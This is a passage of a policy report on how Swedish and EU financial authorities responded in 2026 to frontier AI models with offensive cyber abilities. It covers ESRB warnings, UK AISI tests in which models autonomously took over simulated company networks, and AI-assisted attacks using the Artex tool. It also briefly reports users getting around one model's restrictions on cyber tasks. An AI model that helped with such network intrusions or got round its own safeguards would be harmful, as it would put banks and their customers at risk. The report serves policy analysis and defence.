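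The Riksbank was more positive than FI about the sector's existing defences. It said that financial institutions' cyber preparedness had generally been high, and that its own penetration tests, known as TIBER and carried out since 2020, had helped to strengthen it. FI had just found that most of the firms it reviewed lacked complete recovery plans. The two assessments are compatible, partly because TIBER tests measure how well a firm withstands a simulated attack, whereas FI asked firms about their plans, documents and routines. A large bank may be good at stopping intruders and still have an incomplete plan for what to do if one gets through. The tests and the review also covered different sets of firms. According to FI's 2022 report, the Riksbank ran the tests for systemically important firms, while FI's review also covered payment institutions and trading platforms.

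On 1 July, six days before the ESRB published its warning, the Riksbank referred back to its May analysis in *The financial sector is urged to take note* (2026). It repeated that advanced AI models made cyberattacks quicker and easier to carry out, but could also strengthen defences against them.

### The banks' own view of the threat

Swedish banks had reached similar conclusions about the speed of attacks. Finance Sweden, the bankers' association, publishes an annual assessment based on the work of the banks' security specialists. In its *Threat assessment for Sweden's banks* (2026), published in May, it called the threat to information security and cybersecurity "elevated".

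According to Finance Sweden, generative AI had made it easier to write malware and tailor it to a particular target, so more attackers could carry out sophisticated attacks. The time between an attack and the resulting damage was getting shorter. Finance Sweden was particularly concerned about malware that uses AI to change its behaviour during an attack, which makes it harder to detect. It concluded that banks could not rely on prevention alone, so they needed to discover break-ins earlier and put more emphasis on resilience.

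The banks also saw risks in their employees' use of AI. An employee who pastes customer data into an outside chatbot may give the company behind it access to that data. Staff may also rely on answers that sound convincing but are wrong, for example when they assess a borrower or analyse a risk. In 2024, FI found that only about a third of firms had rules for employees' use of generative AI, which suggests that this concern was justified.

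Finance Sweden discussed "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which attackers exploit before anyone can repair them, separately from AI. It called them a significant threat that showed no signs of easing. FI and the Riksbank connected the two more directly by singling out Mythos for its ability to find vulnerabilities. If AI models can find many previously unknown flaws, AI and zero-day vulnerabilities are no longer separate threats.

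Suppliers were a major concern for the banks, as they were for FI. In 2025, attackers broke into Marquis Software Solutions, an American company that supplies marketing and compliance systems to banks. The breach exposed data from at least 74 US banks and credit institutions and affected more than 400,000 customers, although the attackers did not enter the banks' own systems. Finance Sweden also pointed to long outages that year at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, which disrupted many customers at once without an attack.

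Some of the banks' evidence was more reassuring. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website so customers cannot use it, had done less damage in 2025, partly because the banks had improved their defences. Most criminals look for easy targets, and financial firms in Western countries often have better security than companies in other sectors, though that advantage may shrink if AI makes well-defended firms easier to attack. Finance Sweden, the banks' trade association, considered them well placed to manage the new risks by building on their existing security work. But it has an interest in presenting its members as well prepared, and FI's review was less favourable about firms' recovery plans.

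Finance Sweden also asked the Riksbank to define who would do what in the new crisis management function, and how the function would work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the signals intelligence agency and CERT-SE, Sweden's national IT incident response team. It called for a new criminal offence covering denial-of-service attacks, which Swedish law treated as hacking even though the attacker never enters the system.

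## The ESRB's warning of June and July 2026

The ESRB's General Board adopted the AI warning, ESRB/2026/3, on 25 June 2026. The ESRB published it on 7 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 16 July. According to the ESRB's press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" in June. The main change between those ratings was probably the arrival of two AI models with strong cyber skills, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

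The ESRB gave most of its reasoning in a longer report published with the warning, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It worded the report more cautiously than the warning, where it stated the models' abilities as fact. In the report, it wrote that the models "are reported to be" highly capable and that data on their real-world use were limited.

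### From software flaws to a loss of confidence

The ESRB's argument begins with the number of vulnerabilities being discovered. Serious flaws in commercial software used to be found fairly rarely, because finding one took highly skilled specialists a lot of work. According to the ESRB, frontier AI models can reportedly find flaws that have gone unnoticed for years in all major operating systems, and can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Their developers trained them to write good code, not to look for weaknesses in it, so models trained to find weaknesses could be even better at it.

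AI also leaves banks less time to fix flaws, which makes the increase in flaws more serious. Even a patch can help attackers, because it shows them which part of the software was faulty and lets them attack firms that have not installed it yet. The ESRB warned of "unpatchable time windows", in which a bank needs longer to test and install a patch than attackers need to exploit the flaw.

Bank staff currently rank vulnerabilities by how severe they are, how likely they are to be exploited and how much harm would follow, then fix the worst first. This works while only a few vulnerabilities are critical, but if dozens are critical at once, the assessments themselves become a bottleneck.

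A backlog of untested patches can build up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's staff can test 10 critical patches a week and 8 arrive. If software makers then start using AI to find flaws and arrivals rise to 25 a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 60 after four weeks. Clearing it would take six weeks if no new patches came. If arrivals fell back to 8 a week, it would take 30 weeks, because the staff could test only two old patches a week.

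The bank could install the 60 patches untested. If one in 30 caused a fault, it could expect two faults, and either might stop customers' payments. It could keep testing properly, but that would leave 60 known flaws open for weeks, when attackers may need only hours to exploit them. It could also test each patch less thoroughly, but to keep up with 25 a week, it would have to cut the time per patch by 60%. Ranking the patches would help only a little, since all of them are critical.

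Bad patches can do great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The ESRB cited estimates that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, more than $5 billion. Malicious acts account for a relatively small share of major incidents at euro area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). A bank that rushes patches to keep attackers out may therefore cause more of the non-malicious disruptions that banks already suffer most.

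One bank's backlog becomes a problem for the whole system because banks use much the same software, cloud services and open-source components. A flaw in one of these can expose many banks at once, and none of them can repair it alone. EconoTimes reported that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks already begins with an outside supplier. The registers of IT contracts that DORA requires should help supervisors see which firms depend on which suppliers. But the ESRB pointed out that some firms are exempt from keeping a register, and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain.

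Until now, most cyberattacks on the financial sector have harmed one institution at a time. The system copes because attacks seldom succeed or overlap. If AI makes them cheaper and easier to coordinate, they could disable several banks at once, or stop a payment system or clearing house that has no ready substitute. Customers might then lose confidence and move their money, even if each outage was short.

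There is more evidence for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones. Researchers can test whether a model finds flaws, but nobody has yet seen AI-driven attacks cause a run on banks. The ESRB described a plausible way such a crisis could happen but did not estimate its probability.

### Four weak areas and three imbalances

The ESRB named four areas in which frontier AI weakens operational resilience. The first is time, as in the patching example. The second is defenders' ability to test their own systems with AI and to detect attackers who use it. The third is concentration, because banks depend on a few AI developers, who in turn depend on cloud companies and widely used software. The fourth is authorities' ability to adapt their demands on firms, their stress tests and their crisis plans as models improve. That area applies to FI, which in 2022 had staff for only about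 two cybersecurity reviews a year.

Firms may also struggle to keep track of their own AI. A bank may use it in customer chats, internal agents and products bought from suppliers. Staff who do not know where it runs will find a security breach harder to contain.

In the ESRB's view, frontier AI also creates or widens three imbalances. One is between jurisdictions, because almost all leading AI developers are in the United States or China. The ESRB named Mistral, in France, as the only prominent one with headquarters in the EU. A foreign government could therefore restrict European banks' access to the best defensive tools, or threaten to do so as leverage.

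AI favours attackers over defenders because it can do much of the skilled labour that used to make advanced attacks expensive. Groups that could not afford such attacks before may now be able to. Banks can use the same models, but they must keep their services running, follow rules on testing, and wait for suppliers to fix their products. Many also run old systems whose designers gave little thought to security.

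Well-resourced firms also have an advantage, because many security costs are fixed. In another invented example, a security team costing SEK 10 million a year works out at SEK 2 per customer at a bank with 5 million customers and SEK 200 at a bank with 50,000. Weaknesses at small firms can also harm large ones, because the firms are connected. The ESRB suggested that existing industry initiatives could be extended to AI so that firms share the burden of defence.

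### The 32-step test

The ESRB took its main evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, and ran no tests of its own. AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The ESRB estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Models released at the end of 2025 completed an average of about 11 steps, or 34%.

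In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos also solved a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The ESRB was therefore correct that the latest models could complete all the steps, but they often failed.

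AISI also measured how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models could complete reliably. In February it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or a nearly threefold increase a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The estimates are uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more.

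The simulated networks were much easier targets than a bank because they were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI wrote that its results did not show how well models would do against defended real-world systems. The ESRB was therefore relying on a strong trend and on tests that left out most of what a bank spends its security budget on.

### The three scenarios

The ESRB also described three hypothetical scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals use AI to attack small banks, other financial firms and crypto companies. One bank fails and authorities have to wind it up or restructure it, while several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage. Customers move deposits from small banks to large ones and rating agencies downgrade the small ones, but the wider system keeps working.

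In another scenario, foreign intelligence services spend three months secretly gaining access to large banks and financial authorities. Banks notice oddities in their systems but mostly dismiss them as noise. Payments continue as normal. The damage comes slowly, as foreign competitors use stolen information to win business from European banks.

Only the most severe scenario ends in systemic disruption. In it, a hostile state obtains a powerful model and uses it to attack payment and settlement systems, while spreading false information to frighten the public. The state also leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. The financial sector is unprepared because intelligence services had expected the state to use the model against military and energy targets.

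The ESRB's scenarios are closer to the older, more reassuring view of cyber risk than the warning's tone suggests. The Bank of England study that FI cited in 2021 found that only states had the capacity to cause a systemic crisis, and in the ESRB's scenarios criminals acting alone still do not cause one. With AI, however, more states could cause a crisis and criminals could make it worse.

All three scenarios also assume that European institutions cannot use comparable models for defence. This seemed reasonable in June, when US export controls had just cut off access to two of the most advanced models, but it was partly out of date by the time the ESRB published the scenarios.

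### The tests of December 2026

AISI built harder networks after April, and in December the best models beat the hardest one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Experts had reviewed its security design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both OpenAI models took control of their target in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

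GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in that title was presumably its fastest time. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

In the spring, Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from AISI's April results that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. In December, however, the better model worked on a harder network without failing, for about $11 an hour, a rate few human experts would accept.

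Several conditions still favoured the models. Zorz reported that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which in public use are meant to stop them from helping with attacks. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A configuration error also gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, so it differed from most companies' networks.

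AISI thought the models could get better results with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Another evaluator, Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, which covers models able to attack many well-protected systems without human help.

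The December results considerably strengthen the ESRB's case. Sceptics can no longer object, as they could in June, that models have beaten only weakly defended networks and have often failed. However, a bank with an alert security team is still a harder target than anything AISI has tested.

### Whether attackers gain first

The ESRB expects AI to favour defenders in the end. It wrote in the warning that the benefits for defence would probably appear gradually over the next few years, and that attackers would gain more until then. If defenders gained first instead, the best response for banks would be to adopt AI quickly, and they would have less reason to prepare for successful attacks.

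Defenders did have a head start, since Anthropic and OpenAI let selected companies and governments use their strongest cyber models first. Software makers are now fixing flaws on a large scale. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (a separate body from Sweden's), said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

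But a patch fixes a flaw at a bank only when the bank installs it. The record number of patches is good for software security in the long run, but it also creates the heavy workload that the ESRB predicted. A bank that could test only 10 critical patches a week in June would struggle to install a thousand, and each published patch gives attackers a hint about the flaw it fixes.

Defenders also have less freedom than attackers to let AI act alone. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake can usually try again, but a bank whose agent wrongly shuts down a server may stop its customers' payments. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the British centre, argued in September that this imbalance would probably lead to more AI-assisted attacks while automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The ESRB similarly noted that a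 bank risks an outage if it responds to a break-in automatically, but gives the attacker more time if it waits for a human.

By late November, the British centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used cheap, capable open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. They combined these with software originally written for security testing. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. So far, AI has mostly helped attackers find and use old weaknesses faster and at lower cost. This supports the ESRB's point about cost, but there is less sign yet of the wave of new exploits it feared.

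That wave would require attackers to have models as good as the best ones. The ESRB thought attackers would eventually get such models through leaks, theft, their own development or open release. AISI found that two leading open models, which anybody can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, open models would catch up with it between August and November. AISI cautioned that the result did not show whether open models could repeat the recent jumps.

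ECB researchers also expect attackers to benefit. Wendelborn's November study for the ECB, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), found that AI could make attacks cheaper and faster while protection became more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

The ESRB seems right about firms that are slow to fix known problems, since attackers can already use cheap models against them. There may be many such firms. The ECB's latest review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of the banks it covered (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). In Sweden, most firms in FI's review lacked a complete inventory of their IT. The evidence is much more mixed for firms that patch quickly and watch their networks closely.

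After the December tests, the British NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged all organisations to reconsider their risks. Its advice included connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The two measures work best together. If only 10 of the 25 weekly patches in the earlier example were for systems that outsiders could reach, the bank's staff could test those first and still keep up. The other 15 would remain a risk if an attacker got in another way.

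### European access to the restricted models

In spring 2026 most European banks could not use the AI models that worried their supervisors. Anthropic had given Mythos mainly to American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences with Mythos. Payment Expert (2026) reported that George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and member states offering help. The ESRB noted that the developers later gave access to some EU institutions, though not in every member state.

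On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone using them through shared cloud services, so it switched both off worldwide (The Next Web, 2026). Its less powerful models stayed available. In a statement carried by Euronext, Anthropic said the order was probably a misunderstanding. It believed the government had acted after learning that users could get around Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity tasks, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

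The order showed that a decision in Washington could deprive a bank of its defensive tools overnight. It also revived calls for Europe to develop its own AI. Suppliers outside the EU provide over 80% of the technology Europe uses and 70% of its cloud services, according to EU figures cited by Fortune (2026). EU officials were discussing access with the White House while the ESRB was preparing its warning. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe needed the models to find weaknesses in its supply chains, and that the Commission planned to adopt an action plan on AI and cybersecurity in July.

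In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would start restoring access the next day. Both models were available again in Europe, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). The ESRB's report, published a week later, still described access as suspended.

The ESRB was wrong about the state of access to advanced models in July, but right that European banks could not count on it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that, as those restrictions ended, the US government was asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. In November the ECB study still listed unequal access as a risk even for banks with strong cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes.

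Access would not solve everything, because a bank that uses a frontier model to check its own software will find more flaws to repair. The benefit is greatest for software makers, who can fix a flaw once for all their customers, and for banks that have written much of their own software, which nobody else will check for them.

### What the ESRB asked for and left open

The ESRB asked authorities to give the risk appropriate priority in their supervision. It wanted them to make sure that firms' boards are committed to dealing with it, that responsibilities are clear, and that firms plan their responses and invest enough. It also asked authorities to consider more cooperation and coordination within the sector, alongside existing tests such as simulated attacks. For payment and settlement systems, it wanted operators to review their cybersecurity thoroughly and authorities to ensure adequate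 protection. In Sweden, that request concerns the Riksbank more than FI.

The ESRB also called for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new frontier models. It warned that access for only some countries or types of firm would fragment the single market. A supervisor such as FI can do little to secure this access, since AI companies and foreign governments decide who gets it.

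The ESRB described the trade-off between installing patches too quickly and leaving flaws open, but gave no guidance on how to balance the two. It acknowledged in its report that rules on testing and managing changes can slow down defence, but did not propose relaxing them. A supervisor that wants faster patching therefore has to decide for itself how much testing a bank may skip and who is responsible if a patch causes an outage.

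The warning is also vague about the companies whose products create the risk. The ESRB wrote that firms could not solve the problem alone and that AI developers, software makers and the people who maintain open-source software had to help. But it can address warnings only to public authorities. It pointed to the AI Act, which has stricter rules for the most powerful models, and to the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life but will not apply in full until December 2027.

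The ESRB promised to reassess the risk every quarter and to consider further action if needed. It did not say what evidence would lead it to lower the "severe" rating, or what would make it move from a warning to a recommendation.

The ESRB also admitted that no fully effective framework yet existed for limiting the damage if many firms were hit at once. For coordination in such a crisis, it referred to EU-SCICF, the European framework for cyber incidents, which it called "valuable and operational". This description was more favourable than its own assessment in June, which had listed shortcomings in the framework.

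## What FI and the Riksbank asked of firms in July 2026

On 1 July 2026, FI and the Riksbank urged Swedish financial firms to take note of new advice on AI and cybersecurity from Sweden's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, they asked firms to prioritise the risks from frontier AI models. Complying with either request was voluntary, so their effect depended on whether firms thought the work was in their own interest and whether they expected FI to check that it was done.

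### The appeal of 1 July

The Riksbank published the first appeal as a short news item about recommendations the NCSC had issued for organisations in general. One part of the recommendations was for policymakers and managers, and another gave detailed technical advice. The Riksbank and FI urged financial institutions to "take note of" the recommendations so that the sector could better withstand AI-enabled attacks.

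A bank could comply with the literal request by reading the advice and changing nothing. Global Relay's *Sweden issues AI-related cybersecurity guidance amid EU-wide warning* described a stronger request, reporting that the authorities endorsed the recommendations and urged the sector to act on them. That is probably closer to what the authorities meant, since reading advice does not by itself make a firm more resilient.

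Olof Sandstedt, head of the Riksbank's financial stability department, said that dealing with AI was "as much a technical challenge as it is a management issue". A bank's security staff may know within an hour that a server needs an urgent patch but may lack the authority to take the mobile app offline to install it. Managers have to decide in advance who can authorise an outage and how long it can last. DORA already makes directors responsible for IT risk, so Sandstedt was reminding them of an existing duty.

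The two authorities had good reason to refer firms to the NCSC. The centre is part of the National Defence Radio Establishment, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, and so probably knows more about attackers than a financial supervisor does. According to the NCSC's *Tio rekommendationer för bättre It-säkerhet* (2025) ("Ten recommendations for better IT security"), the centre's tasks include compiling cyber threat assessments and serving as a meeting place for private and public organisations. CERT-SE, the national incident response team, joined the centre on the day of the first appeal, so one organisation then provided both threat assessments and help during incidents.

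The NCSC does not enforce DORA, so a bank that follows all of the NCSC's advice still does not know whether FI will consider its patching fast enough, or how much testing FI will let it skip in an emergency.

The workload was already growing when the appeal came out. CERT-SE (2026) reported that in June Microsoft released updates for more than 200 security flaws, its largest monthly batch so far. Microsoft attributed the number partly to advanced AI models, which were finding flaws faster and in more places.

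### What managers can do

Several Swedish groups were working on advice about AI-driven attacks that spring, often with the NCSC's help. In April, Bridges and Bergh Johnsson (2026) published guidance, *Sweden's support for cybersecurity in the age of generative AI*, for a group drawn from government, industry and academia, and thanked the NCSC for its contribution. In June, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, IVA (2026), released a report that a working group had written in close dialogue with the NCSC. The group's members took part in a personal capacity, and their report is separate from the NCSC's own recommendations. They kept it short, with a limited number of priorities for society at large, and planned a more detailed report.

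Managers can start by deciding which services must keep working. A bank's board might put card payments, transfers and customer login first and accept that loan applications can wait a few days. An insurer might choose monthly pension payments and urgent medical claims. Each firm would then trace the systems, staff and suppliers that these services need. A bank may find that its app and its backup channel depend on the same login service.

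How fast a bank fixes a new software flaw depends largely on who may approve the patch. Suppose a software maker announces a critical flaw at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the committee that approves system changes meets at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The bank then waits 88 hours to start installing the patch, while attackers may need only a few hours to write an exploit. If the board has already authorised a duty manager to approve emergency patches, the bank can start that evening. But a hurried patch is more likely to cause an outage, so the board also needs to say which systems the duty manager may change without further testing.

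Swedish firms were making little use of AI for defence when FI surveyed the sector in 2024. Only one of the 83 AI applications they described was for cybersecurity. Pontus Johnson, the professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology who chaired IVA's working group, thought firms had little choice but to use it. Widerberg (2026), in *Efter nya cyberhoten* ("After the new cyber threats"), quoted him on 4 July as saying that human defenders could not keep up, under a headline about fighting AI with AI.

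An AI agent could also stop customers' payments by mistake. It would be sensible to let it act alone when a mistake would do little harm, such as when disconnecting one employee's laptop, and to require human approval before it touches the payment system. An insurer could probably give its agent more freedom than a bank could, since few customers would notice if claims handling stopped for an hour.

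### What security staff can do

The NCSC gave more specific advice on detection and response on 27 November, after attackers began using a tool called Artex. According to CERT-SE's *AI-assisterade cyberangrepp och vikten av grundläggande cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026) ("AI-assisted cyberattacks and the importance of basic cybersecurity work"), Artex is open-source penetration-testing software. It connects existing AI models to testing tools so that they can work automatically, and has no model of its own. Reports from several countries described attacks with Artex on energy, health care and finance.

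CERT-SE warned that firms may need to rethink how they detect break-ins because these attacks move so fast. Many security systems look for technical indicators, such as internet addresses or files known from earlier attacks. Somebody has to spot an attack, identify the indicator and share it before the next victim is hit, which takes too long if the attack is over in an hour.

A bank can reduce this problem by also watching for unusual behaviour. It might raise an alarm when an employee's account opens thousands of customer files at night, even if the attacker's software and address are new. This requires detailed records of activity in the bank's systems. The NCSC already included logging and monitoring in its ten general recommendations in 2025, which were not about AI. Much of the defence against AI-driven attacks is ordinary security work that firms should have been doing anyway.

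The November advice was also that firms may need more staff, greater vigilance and a readiness to take drastic measures at short notice. A bank, for example, might have to disconnect its payment system before it knows whether attackers have reached it. Customers would needlessly lose access to their money if the alarm were false, but waiting for certainty during a real attack may give the attackers time to alter payments or destroy backups. An insurer can usually disconnect with less disruption, and because it may hold sensitive health data, it has a strong reason to act before anyone copies the data.

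The advice also covered having the resources and skills to handle and investigate an incident, for example through an outside supplier. An outside supplier suits a small insurer that cannot pay for specialists around the clock, but works less well in a systemic attack, when many firms may call the same few suppliers at once. A contract that guarantees help within a set time offers some protection, though a supplier with too few specialists may be unable to meet all its guarantees at once.

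John Billow, head of the NCSC, said in November that Swedish organisations could also expect attacks by AI agents. The centre thought events matched its assessment from earlier in the year that automated, AI-supported attacks would probably become more common and more sophisticated.

### The appeal of 7 July

In a second, broader appeal, Finansinspektionen and the Riksbank called on financial institutions to prioritise "identifying, managing and mitigating" the risks from frontier AI models, and to continue strengthening their operational resilience. They mentioned the NCSC's recommendations again, along with a letter on the same subject that ECB Banking Supervision had sent to the chief executives of the banks it supervises.

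FI's director general, Johan Almenberg, said that companies "need to assume that disruptions will occur" and build resilience for that reason. A bank that expects some attacks to succeed will get more from practising how to restore its payment records from backups, or from preparing a simple version of its app that runs on separate servers, than from adding another layer of protection. These preparations also help with outages unrelated to AI, such as those caused by a faulty update, so the money is not wasted if the ESRB has overestimated the threat.

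Almenberg added that this was a priority area in FI's supervision. That remark was the closest either appeal came to a threat, because FI can inspect a firm's recovery plans and impose sanctions if they fall short of DORA.

Erik Thedéen, the Riksbank's governor, spoke more about international cooperation. He said that AI offered the financial sector great opportunities as well as risks, that the risks often crossed borders, and that geopolitical tension made them harder to deal with. He therefore considered an EU warning important, even though the problem was global. He also said that authorities in Sweden and elsewhere were in "close dialogue" with financial institutions about whether they had the capacity to cope.

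The two men's emphases fit their institutions' powers. FI can demand changes from a bank, but the Riksbank mostly has to persuade it. Thedéen had sounded more forceful in 2022, when he led FI and argued for stricter requirements on the most important firms. By 2026 he no longer had a supervisor's powers, and DORA had given FI many of the rules it needed.

Two days after the second appeal, the government gave the NCSC a larger role. In *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* ("Assignment to the National Defence Radio Establishment to coordinate and strengthen society's work on cybersecurity"), it told the centre to coordinate national work on AI-driven cyber threats and to be the national contact point for companies that develop advanced AI models. Billow called this a "natural role" for the centre, according to Nordic Defence Sector's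 *NCSC receives mandate to coordinate cybersecurity linked to AI*. The centre had to report back orally by 13 November.

The contact point could help Swedish banks get access to the best models for defence, an issue that FI and the Riksbank did not address in their appeals. One national body can present the needs of many firms to a developer. But the developer can still refuse, and the US government can still restrict exports.

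### What the authorities left out

Neither appeal contained a deadline, a reporting duty or a new rule. The authorities did not ask firms to send in a plan, name a responsible director or confirm that they had read the NCSC's advice. They also did not mention DORA, the main law FI could use against a firm that did too little.

FI and the Riksbank also made no separate request to insurers, payment firms or fund managers. A large bank with hundreds of security specialists and a small insurer with two IT employees received the same sentence about prioritising the risk. The bank might move specialists from other projects, while the insurer might have to hire people or ask its suppliers to do the work. The appeal included no guidance on what the insurer should do first.

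The appeal set no deadline and asked for no report, so it is hard to tell whether a firm responded to it. A bank that sped up its patching in August may have done so because of the appeal, the NCSC's advice, the news about Mythos or a decision it had made in May.

### The position of the banks

The banks had already accepted much of what the authorities told them in July. Finance Sweden had concluded in its May threat assessment that banks could not rely on prevention alone and needed to put more emphasis on resilience, which is close to Almenberg's argument. Specialists from the large banks had contributed to that assessment, so the appeals probably mattered less to those banks than to firms that had paid less attention.

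In their July appeals, FI and the Riksbank focused on what firms should do and did not address Finance Sweden's May request for clear roles in a crisis. Even a bank that has practised restoring its own systems cannot decide by itself which authority takes charge when several banks' systems fail at once.

Press coverage put little public pressure on firms to respond. *AI hotar finanssystemet* ("AI threatens the financial system"; Andersen, 2026), published in the Swedish business outlet Realtid on 10 July, reported the second appeal and quoted Almenberg and Thedéen, but no bank or insurer.

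### Should FI have demanded more?

There is a good case against writing new rules. DORA already requires firms to patch their systems, test their defences and plan for recovery, and its wording is open enough for FI to expect more as the threat grows. New rules also take time. If FI had spent a year on a detailed rule, the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete could have grown almost sixfold in that time, at the pace AISI estimated in February. A requirement to install critical patches within three days might have seemed strict in July, but by December the British NCSC was advising organisations to patch within hours.

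A uniform rule could also do harm. A bank can often patch a public website quickly, but a hasty change to an old payment system might stop salaries from reaching customers. The bank's staff can judge that risk better than FI can.

This last argument depends on firms knowing their own systems, and FI's spring review gives reason to doubt that they do. Most of the firms lacked a complete inventory of their IT, so many could not say with confidence which systems a new flaw affected. They also still fell short of DORA's binding requirements 16 months after those took effect. If DORA's penalties had not persuaded them to finish their recovery plans, a request without penalties seems unlikely to.

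Voluntary appeals also tend to work best on the firms that need them least. A bank with a strong security team will read the NCSC's advice and know how to use it. A small payment firm may lack the staff to do either, and attackers can use cheap AI tools to look for such firms.

Even a well-informed firm may decide that more security is not worth the money, because others would bear much of the damage from its failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank could spend SEK 20 million on faster recovery, reducing its own expected losses by SEK 15 million and those of its customers and other banks by SEK 30 million. The total benefit would be SEK 45 million, but the bank itself would lose SEK 5 million, which gives it a financial reason to refuse. Asking the bank to invest does not change these amounts. But if the bank believes there is a 50% chance that FI will inspect it and fine it SEK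 20 million for inadequate recovery plans, refusing adds SEK 10 million to its expected losses, and the investment becomes worthwhile for the bank.

FI could also have chosen an option between an appeal and a new rule by asking firms to submit an action plan by a certain date and leaving the contents to them, much as the ECB did with its deadline of 31 October. It could have used its existing power to demand information, backed by a conditional fine. The speed of AI development is not a reason to reject this option, since a firm can update a plan far more easily than FI can update a rule.

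Asking firms for action plans would have had drawbacks too. Security staff would have had to write them during the summer, while handling a record number of patches, and FI would have needed people to read them. A firm can also write a convincing plan and not carry it out. An inspection gives FI better evidence, but only about the few firms it has time to visit.

On balance, FI was right not to write new rules, but its reasons for not setting a deadline were weaker. It already knew from its own review that most of the firms it had examined had gaps in their recovery plans, and it could have given those firms a date for closing the gaps without predicting anything about AI. Instead, firms had to infer from Almenberg's remark about supervision that FI might check on them, which it began to do in September.

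## How other European authorities acted on the same warning

Most European authorities responded to AI-driven cyber threats much as Sweden did, by urging firms to apply existing rules faster. ECB Banking Supervision went further and asked each of the largest banks in the banking union for a written action plan by 31 October 2026. The three European Supervisory Authorities published examples of useful measures, the Danish supervisor set out seven expectations, and Norway's authorities backed the warning without setting a deadline. Several authorities had begun this work before the ESRB published its warning, so not everything they did was a response to it.

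### The ECB's letter

On 7 July, the day of the warning and the second Swedish appeal, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of about 110 banks, according to Colliander's (2026) *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* ("The new threat to banks is AI, not credit"). In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) described a long-term shift that made existing cyber risks faster and larger without creating entirely new ones.

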